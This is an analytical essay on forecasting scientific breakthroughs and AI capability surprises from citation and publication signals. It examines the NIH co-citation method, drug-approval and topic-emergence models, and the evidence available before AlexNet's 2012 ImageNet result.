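To estimate a particular group's odds of success, a forecaster needs something measurable that distinguishes successful groups from others before they succeed. Publication databases are an obvious source because they hold millions of dated papers and the citations between them. But *The Boundary-Spanning Mechanisms of Nobel Prize Winning Papers* (2021) calls most citation measures lagging indicators, because citations can take many years to build up.

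Several teams have tried to get around the delay by measuring whole topics, on the theory that a topic starts growing before its best papers become famous. In the most ambitious attempt, *Prediction of transformative breakthroughs in biomedical research*, Davis, Busse and colleagues (2025) at the US National Institutes of Health reported a pattern in co-citation networks that appears up to twelve years before a breakthrough. Their method is good at finding topics that scientists are rushing into, but it is unclear how much it adds beyond that. None of these methods forecasts what an AI system will be able to do.

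### How the NIH method works

The method starts with PubMed, the main database of biomedical research. *Mirror mirror on the wall, what is the fairest funding call?* (Townson, 2026) reports that the co-citation network covers 17.2 million papers. An algorithm looks for clusters, which are groups of papers with many links to each other and few to papers outside the group. Willis, a co-author of the study, puts the number of clusters at roughly 50,000 in the essay *Making Our Own Luck*. Each cluster represents a topic. The clusters seem meaningful because their papers are more similar in content than papers in the same specialist journal.

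Davis and colleagues drew a separate map for every year from 1981 to 2017, using only papers and citations that existed by that year. The yearly citation ratio for neural networks lacked this safeguard. They followed each cluster from one map to the next, which shows topics growing, splitting and merging.

Three measurements matter most. Suppose that a cluster has 400 papers on the 1996 map. If 180 of them came out that year, 60 moved in from other clusters and 160 belonged to the same topic in 1995, then

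new share = 180/400 = 45%

imported share = 60/400 = 15%

The remaining measurement is influence, which compares a paper's citations with those of other papers of the same age and field. A logistic regression turns such measurements into a single score between 0 and 1:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is one measurement. Fitting the model means finding values of a, b₁, b₂ and so on that give known breakthroughs high scores and other topics low scores.

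For the known breakthroughs, Davis and colleagues chose 21 topics that had won major prizes. Each showed a burst of new papers, many of which quickly became influential. The share of new papers was the best single indicator, and these topics also merged with others more often than ordinary topics did. Willis reports that the pattern appeared on average five years before the discovery and up to thirty years before the prize. Only four or five topics a year show it, or about one in 11,000.

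### How often the signals were right

Davis and colleagues then looked for the pattern across all of PubMed in two periods, 1994–1997 and 2014–2017. Accounts of the result disagree. Townson counts 18 signals across both periods, of which 16 led to major awards, one was a false positive and one is undecided. Willis counts 18 in the earlier period alone and says 17 led to breakthroughs. These are probably the same 18 topics. One of Willis's 17 is a set of questionnaires for measuring the quality of life of people with HIV, for which the team found no significant award, and leaving it out gives Townson's 16. Willis's dates also fit better, because four or five signals a year would give about 18 in four years, not eight.

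On either count, precision (the share of flagged topics that succeed) is around 90%. With only 18 cases, the 95% confidence interval for 17 successes runs from 73% to almost 100%. Some of the 18 may be among the 21 breakthroughs that shaped the model, since those date from 1984 to 2014.

A more serious problem is the lack of a comparison group. As Gracia (2026) points out in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, the NIH study judged its signal against prize-winning discoveries and not against a population of candidate topics. The successes include a Nobel Prize for directed evolution, a National Medal of Science for sequencing the human genome and an American College of Surgeons award for a way of repairing damaged arteries. With so many awards available over twenty years, a fast-growing, highly cited topic has a good chance of leading to one whether or not it shows the full pattern.

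Most of a topic-detection method's apparent skill may come from simple filters, such as requiring that a topic is already growing. Gracia, who runs a company that sells topic detection, counted a PubMed topic as a champion if its yearly papers tripled within three years and reached 100. He could expect 1.8 champions among 120 topics drawn at random from all those he tracked, and 26.7 if he drew only from topics that met his detector's entry requirements.

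The 18 signals also don't measure the method's recall, the share of all breakthroughs it would have flagged. Willis acknowledges that it may miss some. A forecaster can therefore treat a signal as encouraging, but has no grounds for dismissing a topic that lacks one.

The one clear false positive was research on the class of painkillers that includes Vioxx and Celebrex, which met every requirement of the algorithm. Companies promoted both drugs as effective and non-addictive. Vioxx won US approval in 1999. Five years later, researchers showed that it could cause serious heart problems, and its maker withdrew it. Celebrex is still on sale with a warning. Counts of papers and citations cannot distinguish a promising drug from a dangerous one until the trials are in. Willis defends the method by saying that people relying on expert opinion at the time would have made the same mistake. That is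 true, but it also suggests that the signal reflects the experts' enthusiasm instead of checking it independently.

### Early compared with what?

The five-year lead depends on which event counts as the breakthrough. The table compares five of the signals that Willis mentions, in the essay or in replies to readers, with what scientists had already achieved by then.

| Topic | Signal | Already achieved | Still to come |
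|---|---|---|---|
| Leptin and obesity | 1996 | Gene found in 1994, hormone identified in 1995 | Lasker Award, 2010 |
| Directed evolution of enzymes | 1994–1997 | Frances Arnold's first evolved enzymes, 1993 | Nobel Prize, 2018 |
| Human genome | 1994–1997 | Public project under way since 1990 | Draft sequence, 2001 |
| Super-resolution microscopy | 1994–1997 | Stefan Hell's theoretical proposal, 1994 | Working demonstrations, 2000 and 2006 |
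| Optical coherence tomography angiography (eye imaging) | 2016 | Underlying imaging method, 1991 | Lasker Award, 2023 |

Willis's longest example is leptin. Scientists had known since about 1950 of a strain of mice with an inherited tendency to overeat, and they suspected that something in the blood controlled appetite. In 1994 Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues identified the gene. Three prominent papers in 1995 showed that it produces a hormone, leptin, which regulates appetite and body fat. The signal appeared in the 1996 data. That was fourteen years before Friedman and Douglas Coleman won the Lasker Award, but two years after the discovery of the gene, when obesity researchers hardly needed an algorithm to recognize the work's importance.

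Leptin also shows that a scientific breakthrough may not bring the practical result people expect. Most people with obesity already have plenty of leptin, and giving them more does little. Someone who took the 1996 signal to mean an effective obesity drug was close would have been wrong for well over a decade, and the drugs that eventually worked act on a different hormone.

The human genome is also a weak example, because the project had a public budget and a target date. Super-resolution microscopy is the best case for the method. In the mid-1990s, researchers had proposed a way to see details smaller than the supposed limit of light microscopes, but no working instrument existed. A forecaster who acted on that proposal would have been several years ahead of the first demonstration.

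These examples suggest that the method mostly detects topics that scientists are already moving into. Willis gives a similar explanation, that a foundational advance, "or something like it", attracts scientists who want to take part in a major discovery, and they change direction to work on it. The signal could still be useful, because scientists who stake several years of their careers on a topic may know something that outsiders don't. But their arrival also helps bring about the success that the signal is supposed to predict, because more people produce more results, citations and candidates for prizes. Testing whether the method detects more than popularity would require comparing flagged topics with others that had grown just as fast.

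A signal that arrives late can still be useful for some purposes. NIH's *What is a predicted breakthrough and what is the video showing* uses the example of HER2-low breast cancer, a type of tumour with small amounts of a protein that several drugs target. Papers about it increased steadily from 2018, and the United States approved the first drug for it in August 2022. The idea was already known in 2018, since a large trial of that drug began late that year, but a patient group wondering when a treatment might be available would still have learned something from the rise in papers.

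The method is less suited to finding marginal communities. Townson reports that the breakthrough topics appeared in journals with average citation rates between the 79th and 97th percentiles. Davis and colleagues used this to argue against relying on journal prestige, because 135 ordinary topics had higher averages. But it also means that the breakthrough topics were not in marginal journals when the signal appeared.

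In a discussion on the Good Science Project newsletter, a research administrator objected that citation bursts reward fields whose members have the money to switch topics quickly. Willis replied to another reader that the mathematics makes it hard for a group to trigger the signal by citing itself. That protects against manipulation, but it also makes it hard for a small group to trigger the signal with good work that hardly anyone else cites.

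### Predicting where new drugs will come from

The same approach can forecast practical use instead of prizes. In *Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research*, Arabi and Hutchins (2026), who had both worked on the NIH study, tried to predict which topics would produce a drug approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

They divided the biomedical literature with an algorithm that looks for high modularity:

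Q = (1/2m) Σ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m)

The sum covers pairs of papers in the same cluster. Aᵢⱼ is 1 if papers i and j have a citation link and 0 otherwise, kᵢ is the number of links paper i has, and m is the number of links in the whole network. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is roughly the number of links expected between the two papers by chance. Q is therefore high when clusters contain many more links than expected by chance.

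For 99 drugs approved between 2012 and 2017, Arabi and Hutchins found the papers reporting the trials on which the FDA had based its decision. They counted a cluster as a success if it later contained one of those papers. They then trained the model to recognize what such clusters had looked like years earlier, again using only the citations available at the time. Recent growth was one of the best predictors. More surprisingly, so was a high share of reviews and editorials compared with original research, which suggests that the model was partly measuring excitement.

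The model reached an F1 score of 0.84, where

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

P is precision and R is recall. The score overstates how well the model would do in practice, because the sample had equal numbers of successes and failures, whereas very few real topics produce a new drug. Suppose the model catches 84% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, which gives an F1 of 0.84 on a balanced sample. If only one topic in 100 succeeds, then among 10,000 topics it will flag 84 successes and 1,584 failures, a precision of about 5%. A stricter cut-off would raise precision, but the model would miss more successes. Arabi and Hutchins published 43 high-scoring topics for 2025 from tens of thousands, but they kept only one topic for each main subject term, so the 43 don't show how many topics passed the cut-off.

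The lead times are better evidence. The model flagged the topics of 81 of the 99 drugs before approval, about 65% of them at least eight years before. For 29 drugs, Arabi and Hutchins could also find when mid-stage trials began, and the signal came before the trials in 86% of cases. The model also flagged eight of ten best-selling drugs that were not used to train it. On average, the successful topics scored well above other topics of similar size on the same disease.

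Arabi and Hutchins then ran a test that the NIH study lacks. They took 21 drugs that had looked promising in mid-stage trials but failed in larger ones. The model had flagged the topics of 13 of them, on average seven years before the failure. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a signal appears before a success than before a failure:

(81/99)/(13/21) = 0.82/0.62 = 1.3

Multiplying the odds by 1.3 would raise a 50% chance of success to only 57%. Even this small effect is uncertain. The paper's p-value of 0.55 for the difference between the two groups doesn't match the counts. Fisher's exact test on those counts (81 of 99 and 13 of 21) gives about 0.08, which is still above the usual threshold for significance.

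The signal helps separate promising topics from ordinary ones, but it is a poor guide to which promising candidates will work. The cancer drug iniparib was one of the candidates that failed, while olaparib and niraparib, which Arabi and Hutchins place in the same class, later succeeded. The model was also much better at identifying diseases than at identifying the drugs that would treat them.

### Predicting growth, new topics and new combinations

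Other methods forecast events within the literature itself, which are easier to score. Richard Klavans and Kevin Boyack predict exceptional growth. In a 2020 study that Gracia reviews, they divided the Scopus database into about 100,000 communities of papers and forecast which would grow unusually fast over three years. Their measure of accuracy was the critical success index:

CSI = hits/(hits + misses + false alarms)

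A US intelligence research programme had earlier set a target of 25% for the index, and Klavans and Boyack's forecasts beat it in six of nine fields. If a forecaster flags 100 topics, gets 40 right and fails to flag another 60 that do take off, the index is 40 out of the 160 topics flagged or missed, or 25%. Precision and recall are then both 40%. That is respectable for rare events, although most of the flagged topics would not grow as forecast. Klavans and Boyack also named ten communities that they expected to grow exceptionally after 2018 and promised to check them once the 2021 data were in. Gracia looked for that check but did not find it. A later study extended the horizon to four years.

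AUGUR, a system that Angelo Salatino and colleagues built for computer science, tries to detect topics before they have names. It looks for established topics whose researchers are increasingly working together. For example, if databases, logic and web research start to share more papers, a new topic may be forming between them. AUGUR compares each such group with the topics that appear in the next two years. A topic counts as having appeared once it has five publications.

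On 1,408 topics from 2000 to 2011, AUGUR's precision reached 0.86 and its recall 0.76 in the best years. Both were lower for recent years, which its developers attribute to topics that had yet to appear in their data. AUGUR is the only method here that could detect a community while it is still tiny, and it already covers computer science. But five papers is a very low threshold, and most topics that reach it will never produce a notable result, so a forecaster can infer almost nothing from AUGUR's precision about the chance of a capability surprise.

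Mario Krenn and colleagues build networks of concepts instead of papers. They link two concepts that appear together in published work, then try to predict which links will form next. Krenn and Anton Zeilinger did this for quantum physics in 2020, and in 2023 Krenn and a larger group published a benchmark made from about 143,000 AI papers. In 2025, Gu and Krenn also predicted which new pairs of concepts would attract many citations.

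The usual score for such models is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen pair that forms a link above a randomly chosen pair that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Gu and Krenn reported values above 0.9. In *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics* (2026), Maillart, Chataing and colleagues reached 0.954 to 0.967 for forecasts one to five years ahead in quantum computing, robotics, advanced materials and neural implants.

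Their higher score doesn't show that their forecast is better, because they used different data from Gu and Krenn, did not run their model on the earlier benchmarks, and predicted only whether two concepts would appear together, not whether anyone would cite the result. Many of their concept pairs were already linked at the start. At the longest horizons, the most useful predictor was whether that link existed, so part of the high score comes from predicting that existing combinations will continue.

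Their model also relies heavily on the Adamic–Adar index, which adds up the neighbours that two concepts share:

AA = Σ 1/log|N(w)|

Here w is a shared neighbour and |N(w)| is the number of concepts linked to it. With natural logarithms, a neighbour with 10 links adds 0.43 and one with 1,000 links adds 0.14, because sharing a neighbour with few links is more informative. Two concepts with no shared neighbours score zero. The index therefore favours combinations within closely connected areas. It gives its lowest ranks to distant combinations, which Shi and Evans found more likely to become highly cited.

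| Method | What it predicts | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Davis and colleagues | Breakthroughs, mostly judged by prizes | 17 of 18 signals correct, by Willis's count |
| Arabi and Hutchins | Use: a topic yields an approved drug | F1 of 0.84 on a balanced sample |
| Klavans and Boyack | Exceptional growth in papers | CSI above 25% in six of nine fields |
| AUGUR | A new topic reaches five papers | Precision up to 0.86, recall up to 0.76 |
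| Gu and Krenn | Citations to new pairs of concepts | AUC above 0.9 |
| Maillart and colleagues | Two concepts appear together | AUC of 0.954 to 0.967 |

The last column can't be used to rank these methods, because the outcomes differ in difficulty and the scores measure different things. Nearly all of the results also come from tests on past data whose outcomes the researchers already knew. Gracia describes one exception, in which Khanbayov and Kurban fixed their criteria on data from 2017 to 2021 and scored them on 2023 to 2025. Of the topics they flagged, 27% succeeded, compared with 13.5% of all topics, and they caught 63% of the successes. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, which is a better guide to how useful such signals are in practice than the scores in the table, though it too concerns publication trends and not capabilities.

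### Applying the signals to AI

Some obstacles to using these methods for AI are practical. The NIH maps cover PubMed, which contains only a small part of AI research, and they don't yet include preprints, the versions of papers posted before peer review. Most important AI papers appear first as preprints. preLights' *Can we spot scientific breakthroughs before they happen?* (2026) lists preprints among Willis's plans for future work. Other maps already include them. ETO's *Documentation*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, describes research clusters built from more than 280 million publications, including those on arXiv, the main preprint server for AI. ETO groups papers by direct citations and similar wording, so a new paper can join a cluster before anyone has cited it.

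AI's rapid growth would also distort the strongest NIH indicator. If a topic grows by a fraction g in a year, with no papers arriving from other topics, its share of new papers is

g/(1 + g)

A topic growing by 10% a year has a new share of 9%, and one that doubles has a new share of 50%. In a field where many topics are growing quickly, a cut-off chosen for biomedicine would flag far too many of them, so a forecaster would have to compare each topic with the rest of AI at the time. Maillart and colleagues also found that their forecasts were worse in fast-growing fields. Their predictions of how strong a link would become stayed accurate for five years in fields growing by 9 to 11% a year, but deteriorated from the third year on in robotics and quantum computing, which were growing by 15 to 23%.

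Yearly maps are also slow. Two papers are co-cited only when a third cites both, and researchers need time to read them, do their own work and publish it. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI announced o1, so a yearly map could have missed the whole interval. Yearly maps can still show slower developments. Google published the Transformer in 2017 and OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. A map from the end of 2018 would probably have shown researchers quickly taking up the new architecture, after its invention but well before the surprising capabilities appeared.

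Unpublished work is a harder problem. The NIH method relies on scientists publishing work on the topics that interest them, and the leading AI laboratories often have commercial reasons not to publish. OpenAI, for example, revealed little about how it had trained o1. A company can move hundreds of researchers to a new idea without the change appearing in any citation database. A burst of university papers may then mean only that universities are catching up with something a company did a year earlier.

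The largest gap in these methods is that none of them predicts a capability, and even a complete record of AI research wouldn't close it. A topic can grow, collect citations and win prizes without any system passing a test that it used to fail. Forecasters might be able to build a method that predicts capabilities by adapting Arabi and Hutchins's procedure. Instead of starting from pivotal drug trials, they would identify the papers that first reported a surprising benchmark result, find the clusters those papers belonged to and check what the clusters had looked like several years before. They would also have to include ordinary clusters in the comparison, in proportion to how often they occur.

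Forecasting capability surprises well from publication and citation signals would be difficult. Few surprises have been well documented, and many recent ones would fall in the same enormous cluster of papers on large language models. In 2022, a signal from that cluster could have supported a general expectation of progress, but a forecaster could not have used it to predict whether to expect an Olympiad gold medal, a high score on a reading test, or neither. That prediction requires evidence about what the systems can do.

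The methods also miss work that has yet to be recognized, which matters especially for marginal communities. *Delayed Recognition*, by Zhao, Korobskiy and Chacko, studies "sleeping beauties", publications that receive little recognition for some time and then a burst of it. It extends the idea to pairs of papers that later authors suddenly start citing together. Until they do, a co-citation map shows no link between the papers, however good the idea is. Linnainmaa's and Werbos's versions of backpropagation received little recognition in the 1970s and early 1980s.

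A small community that keeps working steadily on one idea has a similar problem, because its share of new papers stays low. The NIH method would probably have flagged neural networks in the late 1980s, when many newcomers were joining, before the field's second decline. It would probably have flagged nothing in 2005, when Hinton, LeCun and Bengio's small group was still at work, seven years before AlexNet.

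## Reading signals outside papers: the run-up to AlexNet, 2006 to 2012

Citation data would probably not have warned forecasters about AlexNet, but contests, products and job moves might have. A fair test of these signals uses only what was public at each date in the years before 2012.

AlexNet was the program that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Programs trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. Each program could make five guesses per photograph, and its "top-5 error" was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. AlexNet's error was 15.3% and the runner-up's was 26.2%, according to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of the 2012 paper with a new prologue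 and epilogue.

Five signals are worth checking, and each can be reused for other communities:

- A neighbouring win is a first place or a record on a task that resembles the target task.
- Improvement with computing power means that the same method makes fewer errors as its users give it larger models, more data or longer training.
- Independent replication means that a separate group, with its own code, gets a similar gain.
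- Adoption by rivals means that people who had relied on a competing method switch to the new one.
- Movement of staff means that members of the community take jobs or internships at organisations with far more money and computing power.

### Small gains, 2006 to 2010

In the early 2000s, few researchers thought they could train networks with many layers from random starting weights. As backpropagation carries the error signal back through the network, it multiplies the signal by the slope of each unit's response. For the S-shaped response that was standard then, the slope is at most 1/4. Along a path of eight connections with weights of 1, the signal therefore shrinks to at most (1/4)⁸, or 1/65,536, of its original size.

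In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh found a way around this with the deep belief network. They trained one layer at a time to model its own input, without labels, and fine-tuned the whole network only afterwards. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) explain the procedure in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*. A layer turns an example into a pattern of active hidden units and uses that pattern to reconstruct the example. The weight between input i and hidden unit j then changes by

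Δwᵢⱼ = ε(⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩reconstruction)

where ε is a small step size and each bracket is how often the two units are on together, first for real examples and then for reconstructions. The weights stop changing once the two frequencies match.

The new networks' test results gave forecasters little reason to act, because they barely improved on earlier ones. The usual test was MNIST, a benchmark with 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. In 2003, a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, reached an error rate of 0.40%. Adding layer-by-layer training in 2006 lowered it to 0.39%, or one fewer misread digit in 10,000.

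The next result came from speech. At a workshop in December 2009, the Toronto group applied pre-trained networks to TIMIT, a small collection of recorded sentences. *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, 2013) reports that the network was only slightly better than the best existing single system. Researchers at Microsoft looked at the errors and found that the two systems failed on different things, which a forecaster could not have seen from the scores alone. This difference persuaded the researchers to keep studying the networks.

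In March 2010, a group at IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, Switzerland, dropped the pre-training altogether. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, trained ordinary networks with ordinary backpropagation on a graphics card, which was about 40 times faster than a standard processor. They also distorted the training images continually, so that the network rarely saw the same one twice. The error fell as the networks grew:

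| Weights | MNIST error |
|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 0.49% |
| 3.3 million | 0.46% |
| 6.7 million | 0.41% |
| 12.1 million | 0.35% |

Each doubling of the weights reduced the error by about a tenth. This is the earliest clear case in the run-up to AlexNet of results improving with computing power. Cireşan and colleagues suggested that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms. But the largest network got only 14 more digits right than the smallest, and a fifth network, with more layers and 8.9 million weights, had an error rate of 0.44%, which was worse than the trend. In 2010 these results were a reason to look for the same pattern on harder tasks.

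### Stronger evidence in 2011

The first large gains came in speech recognition. Systems of the time used hidden Markov models, with a statistical component that scored how well each short stretch of audio matched each possible speech sound. Researchers replaced only that component with a deep network. In Microsoft's voice search, the share of sentences recognised correctly rose from 63.8% to 69.6%.

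Microsoft then applied the same method to Switchboard, a public collection of telephone conversations, and published the results in August 2011. The share of words its system got wrong fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. Conventional systems needed nearly seven times as much training speech and several other refinements to reach 18.6%. By September 2012, IBM had reported a modest drop in errors on broadcast news, from 18.8% to 17.5%, and Google had reported 23% fewer errors in voice input. Hinton and colleagues brought these results together only in November 2012, after the ImageNet contest, but a forecaster who followed speech conferences would have seen most of them earlier.

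These results count as both replication and adoption by rivals, since all three companies already had highly tuned systems of the older kind. Researchers had also begun to move into industry. Two of Hinton's students, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, interned at Microsoft in 2010, and another, Navdeep Jaitly, later interned at Google. In 2011 Andrew Ng of Stanford helped Google start its own deep learning project. The famous moves, Google hiring Hinton and Facebook hiring LeCun, came in 2013, too late to be a warning.

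In computer vision, the best evidence came from a contest to recognise German traffic signs. More than 20 teams took part in the online stage in January 2011. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark's *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)* (2011) lists the Lugano team at 98.98% accuracy and LeCun's group at New York University at 98.97%. Both groups used convolutional networks.

The final took place that August. The organisers, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), compared the programs with people in *Man vs. Computer*:

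| Entrant | Correct |
|---|---|
| Lugano team, several convolutional networks | 99.46% |
| Best human | 99.22% |
| Average human | 98.84% |
| LeCun's group, convolutional network | 98.31% |
| Random forests (many decision trees voting) | 96.14% |
| Simple linear classifier with hand-designed features | 95.68% |

Beating the best human was remarkable, but recognising traffic signs is quite different from classifying ImageNet photos. There were only 43 kinds of sign, and designers make them easy to tell apart. A method simple enough to run on a car's computer classified more than 95% of them correctly.

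CIFAR-10, a benchmark of colour photographs measuring 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories, such as birds and planes, was closer to the target. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) set a record of 19.51% error on it in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*. Another method soon lowered this to 18.50%. In February 2012, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) reached 11.21% in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* by averaging the predictions of several networks. They also reduced the error on Chinese characters, with 3,755 categories, from 10.01% to 6.5%. Training on the characters would have taken over a year without graphics cards.

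### Was the method "forsaken"?

In a 2015 *Nature* review, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that mainstream computer vision and machine learning had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until the 2012 ImageNet contest. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led the Lugano group, objected in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* (2015) that his group's networks had won a prominent contest and broken several records before AlexNet, and that AlexNet was very similar to them.

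The dates support Schmidhuber (2021), who lists four contests that his group's networks won before AlexNet: recognizing Chinese handwriting (May 2011), recognizing traffic signs (August 2011), outlining nerve cells (spring 2012) and detecting signs of breast cancer (September 2012). He overstates some details, such as his claim that the traffic-sign network was twice as good as humans. Its error rate of 0.54% was less than half the average person's 1.16%, but the best person's was 0.78%.

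A contest win doesn't show that the losers have changed their methods, though. The traffic-sign contest took place at a neural network conference, whose audience needed little persuading. Neural networks met real opposition in mainstream computer vision. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall in their prologue that the leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and "therefore provided no insight into how to design a vision system". This seems to have been the 2012 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, which accepted the Lugano group's paper. Even in June 2013, LeCun (2013) told a vision workshop that the field's reliance on hand-designed features was creating "some resistance".

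"Forsaken" was therefore roughly right for mainstream computer vision but wrong for machine learning as a whole. Reviewers often reject good papers, but this rejection was more informative than most because they apparently objected to the kind of method, regardless of its accuracy. Where reviews are public, forecasters can look for the same objection.

Two more results came out in the summer of 2012. In June, Google researchers led by Quoc Le described a network trained on 16,000 processor cores that had set a record on a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories. In July, three months before the contest results, the winning team of Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever posted a paper with two colleagues on dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. They mentioned that one of their networks had reached 42.4% error with a single guess per image on the 2010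 ImageNet test, which was nearly the same task as the contest. The previous record was 45.7%.

### Why more computing power and data should help

Krizhevsky and colleagues explain their result largely by scale. Earlier collections of labelled images contained tens of thousands of examples, which was enough for digits but not for objects that vary as much as dogs or chairs. A network needs many adjustable weights to learn such variety, and AlexNet had 60 million. With so many, it could memorise its training images.

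The network was at serious risk of memorising its training images. Choosing one of 1,000 categories takes log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, so 1.2 million labels supply roughly 12 million bits to set 60 million weights. To reduce the risk, the team cropped and mirrored each image in 2,048 ways and used dropout. More labelled images would have reduced it directly.

Computing power was the other limit. AlexNet did not fit in the memory of one graphics card, so it was trained on two, which took five to six days. A version with half as many units in most of its image-processing layers had a top-5 error 1.2 percentage points higher. Removing a layer also made the results worse. The paper concluded that its results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

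The AlexNet paper appeared in December 2012, too late to help anyone forecast that year's ImageNet contest, but the dataset and software it used had been public for years. Nvidia's CUDA, which let researchers use graphics chips for other calculations, came out in 2006, and the ImageNet dataset followed in 2009. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, ImageNet attracted little attention at first and many people doubted CUDA was worthwhile.

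### What the benchmark's own trend could show

Someone forecasting only from past ImageNet results had just two winning error rates to work with. They were 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, when Xerox won, according to the organisers' *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). A straight line fits any two points, so these results could not show whether progress was linear.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* therefore measures the jump on three scales. It uses an error of 16.4% for AlexNet, from the version trained without extra images. On the ordinary scale, the old rate of progress was 2.4 percentage points a year, so

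jump = (25.8 − 16.4)/2.4 − 1 = 2.9 years

The same calculation gives about four years using the logarithm of the error and about six using its reciprocal. The logarithm treats each halving of the error as equal progress, and the reciprocal gives even more weight to improvements made when the error is already low.

| Scale | Error expected in 2012 | Jump at 16.4% | Jump at 15.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
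| Error | 23.4% | 2.9 years | 3.4 years |
| Logarithm of error | 23.6% | 4.1 years | 4.9 years |
| Reciprocal of error | 23.8% | 5.7 years | 7.1 years |

All three scales give nearly the same forecasts for 2012, all badly wrong. They differ only in how large the error looks afterwards. The runner-up's 26.2% was also worse than forecast, and slightly worse than the previous year's winner. The older methods had stalled while the new one jumped ahead, and no trend line through the winning scores could have shown that in advance.

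The faster progress after AlexNet also mattered more than the jump itself. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives winning errors of 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person. Before AlexNet, the error had fallen by 9% in a year, but from 2012 to 2014 it fell by about 36% a year. A forecaster who accepted AlexNet's 16.4% but assumed the old rate would have expected 13.7% in 2014 and human-level accuracy around 2025, instead of 2015. After a surprise, forecasters should reconsider the rate of improvement as well as the current level.

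Neighbouring tasks offered a better forecast. By February 2012, the Lugano networks had reduced the best previous error by 39% on CIFAR-10 and by 35% on photographed Chinese characters. On characters recorded as pen strokes, the reduction was 26%. In speech, Microsoft had managed 32%. If a deep network did equally well against the 2011 ImageNet winner, its error would be

25.8 × (1 − 0.39) = 15.7%

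at best and 19.1% at worst. AlexNet's 15.3% and 16.4% are close to the optimistic end. This is easier to see in hindsight, because researchers publish the benchmarks on which they win and may leave out the others. Nobody outside Toronto could be sure that a team would enter such a network in 2012, or that training would work at that scale. A sensible forecast in the summer of 2012 might have combined, say, a one-in-four chance of an error between 15% and 20% with a three-in-four chance of something near the old trend. AlexNet would then have carried about 2 bits of surprisal, well below the threshold for a capability surprise.

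### Counting the false alarms

The same signals would also have drawn attention to methods that did not take over. Three were prominent at the time.

Layer-by-layer pre-training helped revive deep learning, but by 2013 Deng and colleagues reported that it was unnecessary when researchers had plenty of labelled data, because starting weights of a suitable size worked too. Anyone who had thought pre-training itself was the key idea would have been wrong about the next several years of vision and speech. Learning from unlabelled data later became central to language models, though in a different form.

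The Fisher vector was the leading method on ImageNet just before AlexNet. To compute it, a program describes thousands of small patches of a photograph by the directions of their edges, then records how they differ from the patches in a typical photograph. A standard classifier uses the resulting list of numbers to label the photograph. Xerox researchers developed the method for images. The winner of the 2011 ImageNet contest used it, as did the runner-up in 2012. Ken Chatfield and colleagues at Oxford tested it against four alternatives in 2011 and found it the best.

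In 2009, the Toronto network narrowly beat the hidden trajectory model, a speech system whose developers at Microsoft had modelled how speech sounds blend into one another as the mouth moves.

The table shows the signals for each method before the 2012 results.

| Signal | Deep networks | Pre-training | Fisher vectors | Hidden trajectory model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring win | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
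| Improvement with computing power | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Independent replication | Yes | Yes | Yes | None found |
| Adoption by rivals | In speech | In speech | Yes | None found |
| Movement of staff | Yes | Yes | None found | None found |

A forecaster who followed every method with at least three signals would have picked deep networks, pre-training and Fisher vectors, and one of the three took over. A forecaster who required only a neighbouring win would also have picked the hidden trajectory model, and so would have been right about one method in four. The true success rate was probably lower, because this count includes only methods that people still remember. Sparse coding, which describes an image as a combination of a few learned patterns, won the first ImageNet contest in 2010 and lost its lead a year later.

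Only improvement with computing power separates deep networks from the rest. The evidence against pre-training was available by 2011. When Microsoft doubled the labelled speech for its voice search, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 71.7%. Adding more unlabelled speech to the pre-training stage instead raised accuracy only to 69.8%. On Switchboard, pre-training reduced the error rate by less than one percentage point.

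This signal deserves more trust than the others because computers and datasets keep growing. A method that benefits from that growth will improve even if nobody has another good idea, while one whose advantage shrinks with more data will fade. Still, choosing the best of five signals after seeing how one case turned out can easily produce a rule that fails on the next case. The other cases offer some support for this signal, since language models improved predictably with computing power before GPT-3.

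### When laboratories hold back results

Forecasters could follow these developments because the researchers published their methods and error rates. Leading AI laboratories now publish much less, so some of these signals are no longer available.

Neighbouring wins become public because companies like to announce them. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a result on the Riemann zeta function, a neighbouring win for the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Anthropic's internal models 45 days after that result. A forecaster who raised the odds of a proof in October would have been right to do so, even without knowing what Anthropic was working on.

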